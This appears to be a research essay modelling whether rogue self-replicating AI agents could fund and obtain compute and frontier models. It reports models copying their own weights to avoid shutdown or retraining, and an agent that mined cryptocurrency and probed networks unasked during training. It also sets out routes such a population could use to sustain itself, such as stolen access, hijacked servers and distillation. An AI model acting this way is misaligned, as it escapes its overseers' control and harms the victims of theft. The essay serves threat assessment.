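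Pan and colleagues reported that a Qwen model copied itself to another server in response to a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut it down. However, it had been instructed to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade. Air and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its own evaluations.

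On this evidence, current models rarely replicate on their own initiative, but a rogue population may be able to form without that. In the chain from Canada to India, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so a single human instruction led all of them to replicate. If whoever wrote such a prompt lost control of the copies, they would become a rogue population even though none of them had the goal of escaping.

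### A training run that mined cryptocurrency

The best-known case of an AI system acquiring resources unasked involves ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba and described in *Let It Flow* (2025). Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

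According to the logs, the agent started these actions itself. It once opened a remote connection to an outside address, and at other times it diverted GPUs meant for training to cryptocurrency mining. It had not been told to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The team attributes the behavior to "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats whatever earns it a reward.

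The paper omits most of the details needed to judge this account, including how much the agent mined, where the proceeds went, and how many runs were involved, and it publishes none of the logs. It's unclear which model was responsible, because the passage attributes the mining to reinforcement learning but appears in a section on collecting training data, for which the team ran several models. "Instrumental" could mean that the agent mined to get money for its task, or only that the mining happened while it was working on the task.

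The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) goes further than the paper it covers. Nothing suggests that the agent copied itself, kept any money or tried to pay for its own computing. But if the account is accurate, an AI system began using computing power to earn money without a criminal directing it, and the team found out through ordinary network monitoring rather than its training measurements.

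### How safety frameworks treat replication

Developers' safety frameworks set out which abilities they test for and what safeguards each ability triggers. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's early framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks, and that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's had similar categories.

Air and colleagues trace how companies' policies on autonomous replication changed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy made it a trigger for ASL-3, a tier of stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, demoted it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Replication stopped being a formal trigger at both companies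 during roughly the same period that measured success rates rose.

One argument for the change is that replication does little damage unless the copies can do something harmful, and frameworks can track harmful abilities such as hacking directly. Another is that a developer's framework can't stop anyone from running another company's open-weight model. METR's argument against the change, quoted by Pan and colleagues, is that misaligned AI can do only limited harm while people can easily catch it and shut it down, and that replication removes this limit.

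Even a restored threshold would only test whether a single model can copy itself. A model that falls short alone might still sustain a population above Crawley and Tanaka's critical size. The threshold would also not cover combinations of models. In the Palisade test, Opus 4.6 could not copy itself, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in only 19% of the runs it did not refuse. When Opus did the hacking and installed Qwen's weights, the rate was 81%.

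## How much could it earn or steal, and how many copies would that run?

In every replication test so far, the researchers supplied the machines. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to pay for the GPUs that the copies run on. A population without an owner can earn the money, steal it, or use other people's hardware without paying. Some of its income might be legal, such as from AI-run businesses, but the maximum it could make from crime is easier to estimate because victims, police and security companies have been counting criminal proceeds for years.

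### What online crime brings in

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in losses reported to the bureau's internet crime complaint centre in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Most of the people who report to the centre are American. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for $3.05 billion, barely more than in 2023. Over half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency, which an AI system could hold without a bank account.

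Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses but warns that this figure is too low, since some victims don't state an amount and others report to a local field office instead. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransom payments worldwide, 25 times as much. According to SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates*, that total could rise to $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments. The final figure for 2024 was $892 million.

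*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That includes about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in thefts and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. The estimate scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then adds the security spending. The 27 earlier estimates reviewed in the paper range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

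Criminals receive much less than $500 billion, because that figure includes defence spending and the money that businesses pay to consultants, lawyers and equipment suppliers after an attack. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million. The Record reports that Chainalysis found a median ransom of $59,565 for 2025. An average and a median from different groups of victims aren't exactly comparable, but a gap of nearly thirty to one is too large for the difference in method to explain. A rogue population could therefore do a great deal of damage while earning little.

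Thieves also lose some of what they take. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 cases in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and got 58% of the money frozen. The frozen money equalled only about 3% of all reported losses. Thieves are most likely to lose large bank transfers that victims report quickly. They can also lose later transfers to an account that has been flagged. In March 2025, the team flagged an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. When a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account a few weeks later, the banks recognised the account and the city's bank recalled the transfer.

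### Sharing the market with human criminals

A newcomer to ransomware would mostly take payments that would otherwise go to other criminals. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that attacks claimed by criminals rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell below 30%. Total payments stayed about the same. If the claims are roughly accurate, the average attack brought in about a third less than in 2024. Sophos finds that 48% of victims pay, but it counts only those whose data the attackers encrypted. On either measure, victims' willingness to pay seems to limit total ransomware income more than the number of attackers does.

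Criminals also compete for machines. Google's analysts found an exposed server that somebody was using to run automated attacks with AI models. The server held tools for removing other attackers' footholds from the victims' systems, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A rogue population would have to evict such competitors and would risk being evicted itself.

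Fraud has more room to grow. Reported losses to investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025. The FBI says criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most of the large cryptocurrency scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. These scams depend on long conversations with each victim, so cheap AI labour could expand them considerably. But human criminals can use the same AI models, and they already have accomplices and bank accounts. The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million.

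Two cases in the FBI's report show how much a single human organisation can take. Indian police dismantled a call-centre network near Delhi that had cost more than 600 Americans at least $48.7 million. An alleged network that the FBI targeted from San Diego had taken more than $40 million from about 500 people. An income of $10 million a year would be modest for a well-organised criminal group, while $100 million would match two or three of these networks. It would also equal 12% of all the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced, or 3% of the email fraud reported to the FBI. An income of $1 billion would exceed the whole ransomware market, and I think it is close to the limit for ordinary crime. A single very large theft could bring in as much, but not every year.

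Even an extra billion dollars stolen might not show up in crime statistics. It would add 0.2% to GovAI's estimate of the damage, and Lukosiute and colleagues think the data are too incomplete to show even much larger increases directly.

### From dollars to GPUs

Suppose that renting one data-centre GPU costs $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 for a full year. An income of $100 million would then pay for about 4,600 GPUs running all year. Prices vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, and at $5 an hour the same income would pay for half as many GPUs.

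One GPU can run several copies because a server works on many requests at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-GPU servers produced about 14,800 tokens (words or parts of words) a second in total. Each user received roughly 20 tokens a second, so one server could produce about 740 answers at once, or some 90 per GPU.

A rogue population would be unlikely to do as well. DeepSeek's engineers had tuned the system for their own model, and they had enough customers to keep the servers busy. The figure also counts only the text the model writes, and agents read far more than they write because they reread web pages, program output and their own notes at every step. I use ten copies per GPU as a middle estimate, with one as a pessimistic case and 90 as a ceiling.

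| Yearly income spent on GPUs | GPUs running all year | Copies at 1 per GPU | Copies at 10 per GPU | Copies at 90 per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 460 | 460 | 4,600 | 41,000 |
| $100 million | 4,600 | 4,600 | 46,000 | 410,000 |
| $1 billion | 46,000 | 46,000 | 460,000 | 4.1 million |

The table assumes that the population spends everything on GPUs. If laundering, frozen accounts and payments to human helpers used up half of its income, it would need to steal twice as much to run the same number of copies. At the top end, it would also have trouble renting the chips, because a customer who wanted 46,000 GPUs would attract any provider's attention. The sums pay only for running an existing model, since training a new one costs far more.

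Under the middle estimate, a copy costs about 25 cents an hour to run, or $6 a day. If each copy earns more than that, the population can spend the surplus on more copies. At $7 a day per copy, with the surplus reinvested monthly, the population grows by a sixth each month and is more than six times larger after a year. If each copy earns only $5 a day, the population shrinks. Income per copy would probably fall as more copies competed for the same victims, so a population that lives on crime would stop growing once the average copy earned only $6 a day. The table shows the population size at which this happens for a market of a given size.

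Small populations pay more per copy. A model with a trillion parameters needs about eight large GPUs even to run one copy, which costs $175,000 a year, so a lone copy would have to earn $480 a day to keep running. Eighty copies could share those GPUs for about $2,200 each per year. This works like an Allee effect, with money instead of skill as the cause. A population could avoid the problem by starting with a smaller model. One with 30 billion parameters fits on a single GPU, so a lone copy would cost $60 a day.

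Sharing servers also makes the copies easier to remove. If 80 copies depend on one server, a provider can remove all of them by closing one account. In the table's middle estimate, 46,000 copies run on only about 570 servers.

In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a population needs about 463 copies before it starts to grow. Running that many would cost about $1 million a year at ten copies per GPU, or about $10 million at one copy per GPU. A criminal group much smaller than the call-centre networks could afford either. Running 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI used on its mathematics problem, would cost about $22 million a year at ten copies per GPU, although a strong open-weight model would be less capable than the one OpenAI used. Cost alone would not keep a population small, and the harder problem is earning the first $1 million before defenders find the copies.

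### Running on stolen access

A population could avoid the rent by stealing access to AI models. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An attacker who gets into a company's cloud account, or finds one of its access keys, can use the company's models until somebody notices. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, handled several cases in 2026. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 a day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst ones before the victims stopped the abuse.

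If model access cost the same as renting GPUs, $100,000 of access a day would be worth about 1,700 GPUs, enough to run about 17,000 copies at the middle estimate. The true number is probably lower, because commercial prices include the developer's profit and the best models cost more to run. Stolen access worth $1 million would equal a year's use for about 460 copies, but they couldn't spread it over a year because it lasts only until the victim or the provider cancels it. In one case, a network of hijacked machines made millions of requests with leaked credentials but lost access after about 24 hours.

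A population that relied on such thefts would need new credentials almost every day. Attackers can use stolen access quickly. Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, that involved nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. But the faster an attacker uses a stolen account, the sooner the bill reveals the theft. Criminals also want this access. Mandiant and Google's analysts found underground shops that resell it, and Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) describes another market that offered stolen access to more than 30 providers at a steep discount. A rogue population with some cryptocurrency could buy access this way.

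Stolen access to servers on which people run their own models lasts longer, because no outside company can cancel the account. According to Infobae, the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 servers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, and were open to anyone on the internet. About half could carry out actions as well as write text.

Nobody has published how many of these servers have a GPU large enough for a useful agent. If one in ten could run a model with 30 billion parameters, a population would have 17,500 servers to run on. With one copy per server and the other numbers from the worked example, a population that started with more than about 600 copies would grow until it reached about 3,900. If only one in twenty were suitable, no population of any size could sustain itself on them. The supply of exposed servers is therefore close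 to the minimum a population would need, and a campaign to put passwords on them could push it below that.

### Botnets, cameras and routers

The largest botnets are far bigger than the populations in the table, but they consist mostly of weak devices. Mirai, a botnet from 2016, infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices at its peak. None of them could have run a modern language model. A cheap camera might have a quarter of a gigabyte of memory to spare, and a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 30 gigabytes.

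In principle, 120 cameras could each hold a slice of the model, but every token would have to pass through all 120 in turn. If each hop across the internet took a twentieth of a second, one token would take six seconds and a 1,000-token plan would take 100 minutes, even if the cameras computed instantly. Anthropic's suggestion that small models could gather computing power from cheap connected devices makes more sense for home computers with good graphics cards than for cameras.

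A population that runs its models elsewhere can still use weak devices to hide where its traffic comes from, scan for more machines to hijack, or earn a little money by mining cryptocurrency.

Some botnets now target AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) describes PoeLLM, which the network company Lumen has tracked since April 2026. Most of its victims seem to run outdated AI software, and each infected server searches for others. Lumen blocked the botnet's traffic on its own network, but the botnet was still finding new victims when Lumen published its findings.

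If each of those 3,400 servers had one good GPU, renting them would cost about $75 million a year. Many probably have none. One of the main targets, LiteLLM, only passes requests to models that run elsewhere, so whoever controls it gains access to accounts instead of chips. PoeLLM also uses the servers it takes over for mining, not for running AI agents. Still, the campaign shows that criminals can take over thousands of AI-related servers within a few months.

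### What the Symantec agent adds

Skynet, the agent whose instructions Symantec captured with a decoy, combines these ways of getting computing power. Symantec published its findings on 21 October 2026. The agent's operators send its instructions to an unprotected AI model they have found, and that model plans the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The model's owner pays for the computing, while the operators stay anonymous and avoid the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts.

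The instructions came with about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, stealing databases and controlling a botnet. A day later, a second request reached the decoy from a different address, with a script for installing mining software that Symantec thinks the attackers wrote for camera servers. The two requests fit the division of labour described above, in which capable machines run the AI model and weak ones earn money.

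Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the decoy did not run the attackers' tools, so Symantec knows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how often it succeeds. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for exposed models or attempts to use stolen keys, and the requests don't show how many agents of this kind exist.

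Skynet is one of several such cases. Between March and May 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs saw three operators take over exposed AI servers, according to Infobae, and two of them loaded ready-made attack tools. Google's analysts think that agents built on such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A rogue population that used these tools would therefore grow faster but lose copies at a higher rate.

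### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the best-known warning about a rogue botnet, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026. Amodei (2026) starts from the July attack on Hugging Face and imagines a more capable swarm of agents that is about as misaligned. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could build a lasting botnet that takes over "the entire internet" and potentially causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning applies only if developers let such a swarm loose, and Amodei doesn't estimate the probability or explain how the takeover would work.

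His damage figure is very large by past standards. Lukosiute and colleagues give a high-end estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017. Hundreds of billions would equal at least twenty such incidents, or a large part of the annual cost of all cybercrime. But the ransomware figures show that damage can be many times what the attackers take, so a swarm would not have to earn anything like that amount.

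In *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026, Axios), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed out that ordinary botnets hijack devices at little cost, while AI agents need models and computing power. Commercial providers can watch for abuse and cut it off, and anyone who uses open-weight models has to pay for the chips. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," he said. Thickstun, who doubts that the best models could escape, made a similar point in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, adding that advanced chips are scarce and that agents would need human help to get many more.

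Lee is right that the cost of running copies limits their number, but the limit seems fairly loose. A thousand copies would cost about $2 million a year, and stolen access or hijacked servers could cover part of that. The cost also doesn't limit the number of devices the copies control, because the machines in a botnet run a small, ordinary program. Three people wrote one that infected 600,000 devices. A few thousand copies could direct a very large botnet if they were good enough at breaking into devices.

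The other main objection is that the internet's hardware and software are too varied. Misra, the Columbia computer scientist, told CBS News that the internet connects billions of devices through millions of routers from different manufacturers with different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip and no single operating system to compromise," he said. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and expensive, and thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

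The cost of an attack rises with the number of different kinds of device, not the number of devices. Suppose that the internet contains 10,000 substantially different kinds, and that a copy needs 1,000 hours to find and exploit a weakness in each. The ten million hours of work would cost $2.5 million at ten copies per GPU, and 46,000 copies would finish in about nine days. If each kind took a million hours instead, the cost would be $2.5 billion, beyond any plausible criminal income. These inputs are invented, and the estimates differ a thousandfold because nobody has measured how much work an AI agent needs for each new kind of target. Some kinds might have no usable weakness at all.

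Finding and exploiting software flaws appears to be getting cheaper. Google's analysts reported that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security. They also saw attackers fully automate the process for the first time. But the same tools produce many attacks that don't work. Hundreds of useless ones appeared online after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October.

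A literal takeover of the internet by September 2027 seems unlikely to me, because a swarm would have to break into nearly every kind of system and keep control while manufacturers and network operators fought back. A smaller version of Amodei's scenario is easier to imagine. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, made the same point to CBS News: "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster." Computing costs don't rule this out, since a few thousand copies are affordable, and neither does the variety of systems, since many networks depend on the same suppliers. The outcome would depend on whether the copies could find new weaknesses faster than the suppliers could fix them, and that depends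 mostly on how capable their model is.

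## Could it obtain a frontier-class model?

A population that wanted a more capable model would have four options. It could train one, rent access to a company's model through an account, run stolen weights, or download an open-weight model.

| Way of getting a model | Cost before the first copy runs | Cost of running one copy | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one on the scale of Grok 4 | About $870 million for the final run | At least 25 cents an hour | Nobody |
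| Renting a frontier model | Almost nothing | At least $2.90 an hour | The provider |
| Running stolen weights | Whatever the theft costs | At least 25 cents an hour | Nobody |
| Downloading open weights | Almost nothing | About 25 cents an hour | Nobody |

The 25 cents an hour per copy is the earlier middle estimate, which assumes ten copies share a GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour. The largest models would cost more to run.

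### Training one from scratch

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Later models may have used more, but most developers don't publish the figure.

If a data-centre GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its top speed, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $870 million. An illicit income of $100 million a year pays for about 4,600 GPUs, which would need nearly nine years to finish the run.

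Other assumptions change the cost but not the conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, at about $2 an hour. The 4,600 GPUs would still need six years to supply that many hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips do useful work at only 15% to 35% of top speed during the main phase of training. It estimates costs for Chinese companies, whose H800 chips have slower memory and connections. At those speeds, the example would cost between $1.0 billion and $2.3 billion.

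Large developers avoid such waits by using far more chips at once. For one large OpenAI run, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s working for 90 to 165 days. A population with a tenth as many chips would also fall further behind the frontier while it trained its model, because the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Most of the cost comes before the final run, when developers test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing bill in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% of the bills of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. If the same shares applied to an $870 million run, the whole project would cost $4 billion to $9 billion. A population earning $1 billion a year, roughly the limit for ordinary crime, would need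 four to nine years to pay for it. By comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Staff would add less to the cost. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Two hundred people at DeepSeek's rates would cost $20 million to $40 million a year. Copies could do some of this work if their model were good enough, though they would compete with the training run for GPUs. Plenty of text for the first phase of training is free to download. Material for the later phase is harder to get, because the model learns by trial and error and needs practice tasks and reliable ways to mark its answers.

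### Training on scattered machines

A population that couldn't rent a data centre might try to train a model on thousands of separate machines. This is difficult because the chips have to stay synchronised. They work through a batch of text, make a small change to the weights, share that change and start again. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update one another several times a second.

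One full update to a model with 72 billion parameters is 72 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A link of 400 gigabits a second, the kind found inside data centres, carries it in under two seconds. A home connection of 100 megabits a second takes more than an hour and a half, and the GPU may sit idle during the transfer.

Researchers have reduced this problem by sending smaller updates less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses for these methods: large cloud companies linking their own data centres, and communities training models over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches an example of the first, a run across a dozen sites that draws ten gigawatts, many times the power of the largest data centres. But such a run requires owning the sites, so a rogue population would be in much the same position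 as the communities.

Community training made progress in 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that anyone could connect. They describe it as the largest run of its kind, and report that the model is competitive with models trained in a single data centre with as much computing or more. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

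*Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, used hardware closer to what a population might hijack. In 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined and left throughout, and none ever held the complete weights. By the rule of thumb, the training took about 2.6 × 10²² operations.

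At that pace, the same 330 machines would need about 18 years to match the training of DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong open-weight model from December 2025. Around 24,000 of them, seven times the number of servers in the PoeLLM botnet, could do it in three months if the method still worked with seventy times as many machines and a much larger model. Training on scattered machines therefore looks possible for small models but not for frontier ones, mostly because a population of rogue AIs would struggle to collect enough machines.

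### Catching up costs much less

Matching a model that already exists is far cheaper than building the first one. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists the training compute where it has an estimate. Three pairs of models show how much less computing the later one needed:

| Closed model (score) | Later open-weight model (score) | Gap in release dates | Compute of the later model |
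|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 21 months | 6 times less |
| GPT-5 (150) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 6 months | 11 times less |
| Grok 4 (147) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146) | 5 months | 120 times less |

Between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the compute needed fell almost threefold a year, but the other two pairs imply a fall of more than a hundredfold a year, which is hard to believe as a general trend. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. The GPT-4 pair is the most reliable of the three, though it understates the fall because DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher.

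Even so, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3.2 would cost only about $7 million at the worked example's prices, and the 4,600 GPUs would finish it in under four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Late developers save money partly by copying ideas and partly by training on the answers of stronger models, a practice loosely called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that distillation could cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. About four billion tokens of training data are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. Buying that much text from a frontier model at $40 per million tokens would cost $160,000.

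Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 71.5% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters answered 62.1%, one with 7 billion answered 49.1%, and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8%. A population that needed a model small enough to run on hijacked home computers would lose a good part of the original model's ability.

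Developing a model also costs much more than the $7 million for a final training run. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. An income of $100 million would cover neither, though $1 billion would cover both almost three times over. But both companies publish most of their models, so a population that matched their spending and results would end up with roughly what it could have downloaded for free.

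### How far behind are the free models?

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

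Other measures give similar answers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and finds that several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind on release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. It also finds that open-weight models are improving faster, although Mozilla campaigns for open models.

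The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking, which matters more to a rogue population than most skills:

- AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which puts it four to seven months behind. The gap for earlier models was six to ten months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached the estimate in the title for its successor, GLM-5.3, in October.
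- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot released a model rivalling the best American ones on key benchmarks only ten weeks later. But general benchmarks don't settle a claim about hacking. Most of the tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest a gap closer to six months than twelve.

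The true gap may be wider than the measured one. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, which comparisons of released models miss.

A model six months behind the frontier can still do a great deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The same list includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year or less. A population on rented servers might therefore be four to seven months behind, and one on hijacked home computers up to a year. Whether either lag would make the population harmless depends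 on how well defenders use their head start.

### What a rented model leaves with the provider

Renting is the only ordinary way to use the newest closed models. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models between them, all available only through services run by the developers or their partners, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

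A copy that writes 20 tokens a second produces 72,000 an hour, which costs $2.88, not counting the tokens it reads. That is more than eleven times the cost of running an open-weight model on a rented GPU, so an income of $100 million a year would support fewer than 4,000 copies instead of 46,000.

Besides closing accounts, the provider can refuse requests, raise the price, retire the model or restrict it to customers it has checked. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations that pass its verification and to some business customers.

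A provider still has to find the accounts it wants to close. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers in more than 13 million exchanges to train its own models. If a company can get that much access, a rogue population spread over many accounts might too, at least for a while.

A population could depend less on a provider by renting a frontier model only for the hardest steps. A copy that wrote 5% of its tokens with Fable 5.2 and the rest with an open-weight model would cost about 38 cents an hour, about 50% more than a copy that rents nothing. If the provider closed the population's accounts, the copy would get worse at difficult work but keep running.

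### Stolen weights

Whoever steals a frontier model's weights gets a strong model that no provider can switch off. Developers' security reports describe limits on who can reach the weights, a requirement that two people approve access, and caps on how fast data can leave the network, but they give outsiders little evidence of how well these controls work. Anthropic aimed the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025 mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim that they would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that targeted the company.

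A cap on outgoing data protects large models best. At 100 megabits per second, copying out the 1,000 gigabytes of weights for a trillion-parameter model takes about 22 hours, which gives the security team time to notice, while copying out the 30 gigabytes of a small model takes 40 minutes.

A stolen model also loses its advantage quickly, since it stops improving on the day of the theft. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, anyone could download something about as good half a year later. Stealing an unreleased model would give the thief a longer lead. The thief would still need enough large GPUs to run it, and would have to steal again to stay ahead.

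### Depending on other people's releases

Unless it steals a better one, a population's best model will usually be the best one whose weights somebody else has published. That limit can tighten if developers stop publishing. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, is closed. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success, and Amazon now publishes a large model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

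If every company stopped publishing weights, existing populations would keep the models they had, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. To get a better model, they would have to steal one or train it themselves. Training would also get harder, because catching up cheaply depends on public research and on stronger models to learn from.

As long as new models keep coming out, a population can improve without earning anything or making discoveries of its own. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a population of 300 copies is below the critical size, but it would start to grow if a newly released model let 16 copies succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%.

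## Could a single theft make it rich overnight?

Even at $1 billion a year, a population living on crime would need years to pay for a frontier training project. One very large theft could bring in that much overnight. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Five days later, the FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor again. North Korea denies it. Most of the money left Binance's wallets within 20 minutes, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026).

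### A few thefts bring in most of the money

Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion in stolen cryptocurrency between January and early December 2025. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) reports that the Bybit theft made up about 44% of this, and that the three largest thefts made up 69% of the losses from exchanges and other services. According to Payment Expert (2025), the largest theft was more than 1,000 times the size of the median, which puts the median below $1.5 million. The 158,000 thefts from personal wallets totaled $713 million, or about $4,500 each.

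Losses were even more concentrated the following year. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) puts them at $8.74 billion through October, with Binance accounting for 73%. As with ransomware, more attacks did not bring in more money. Thieves hit 325 targets, up from 120 in the same ten months of 2025, but without Binance they took 5% less.

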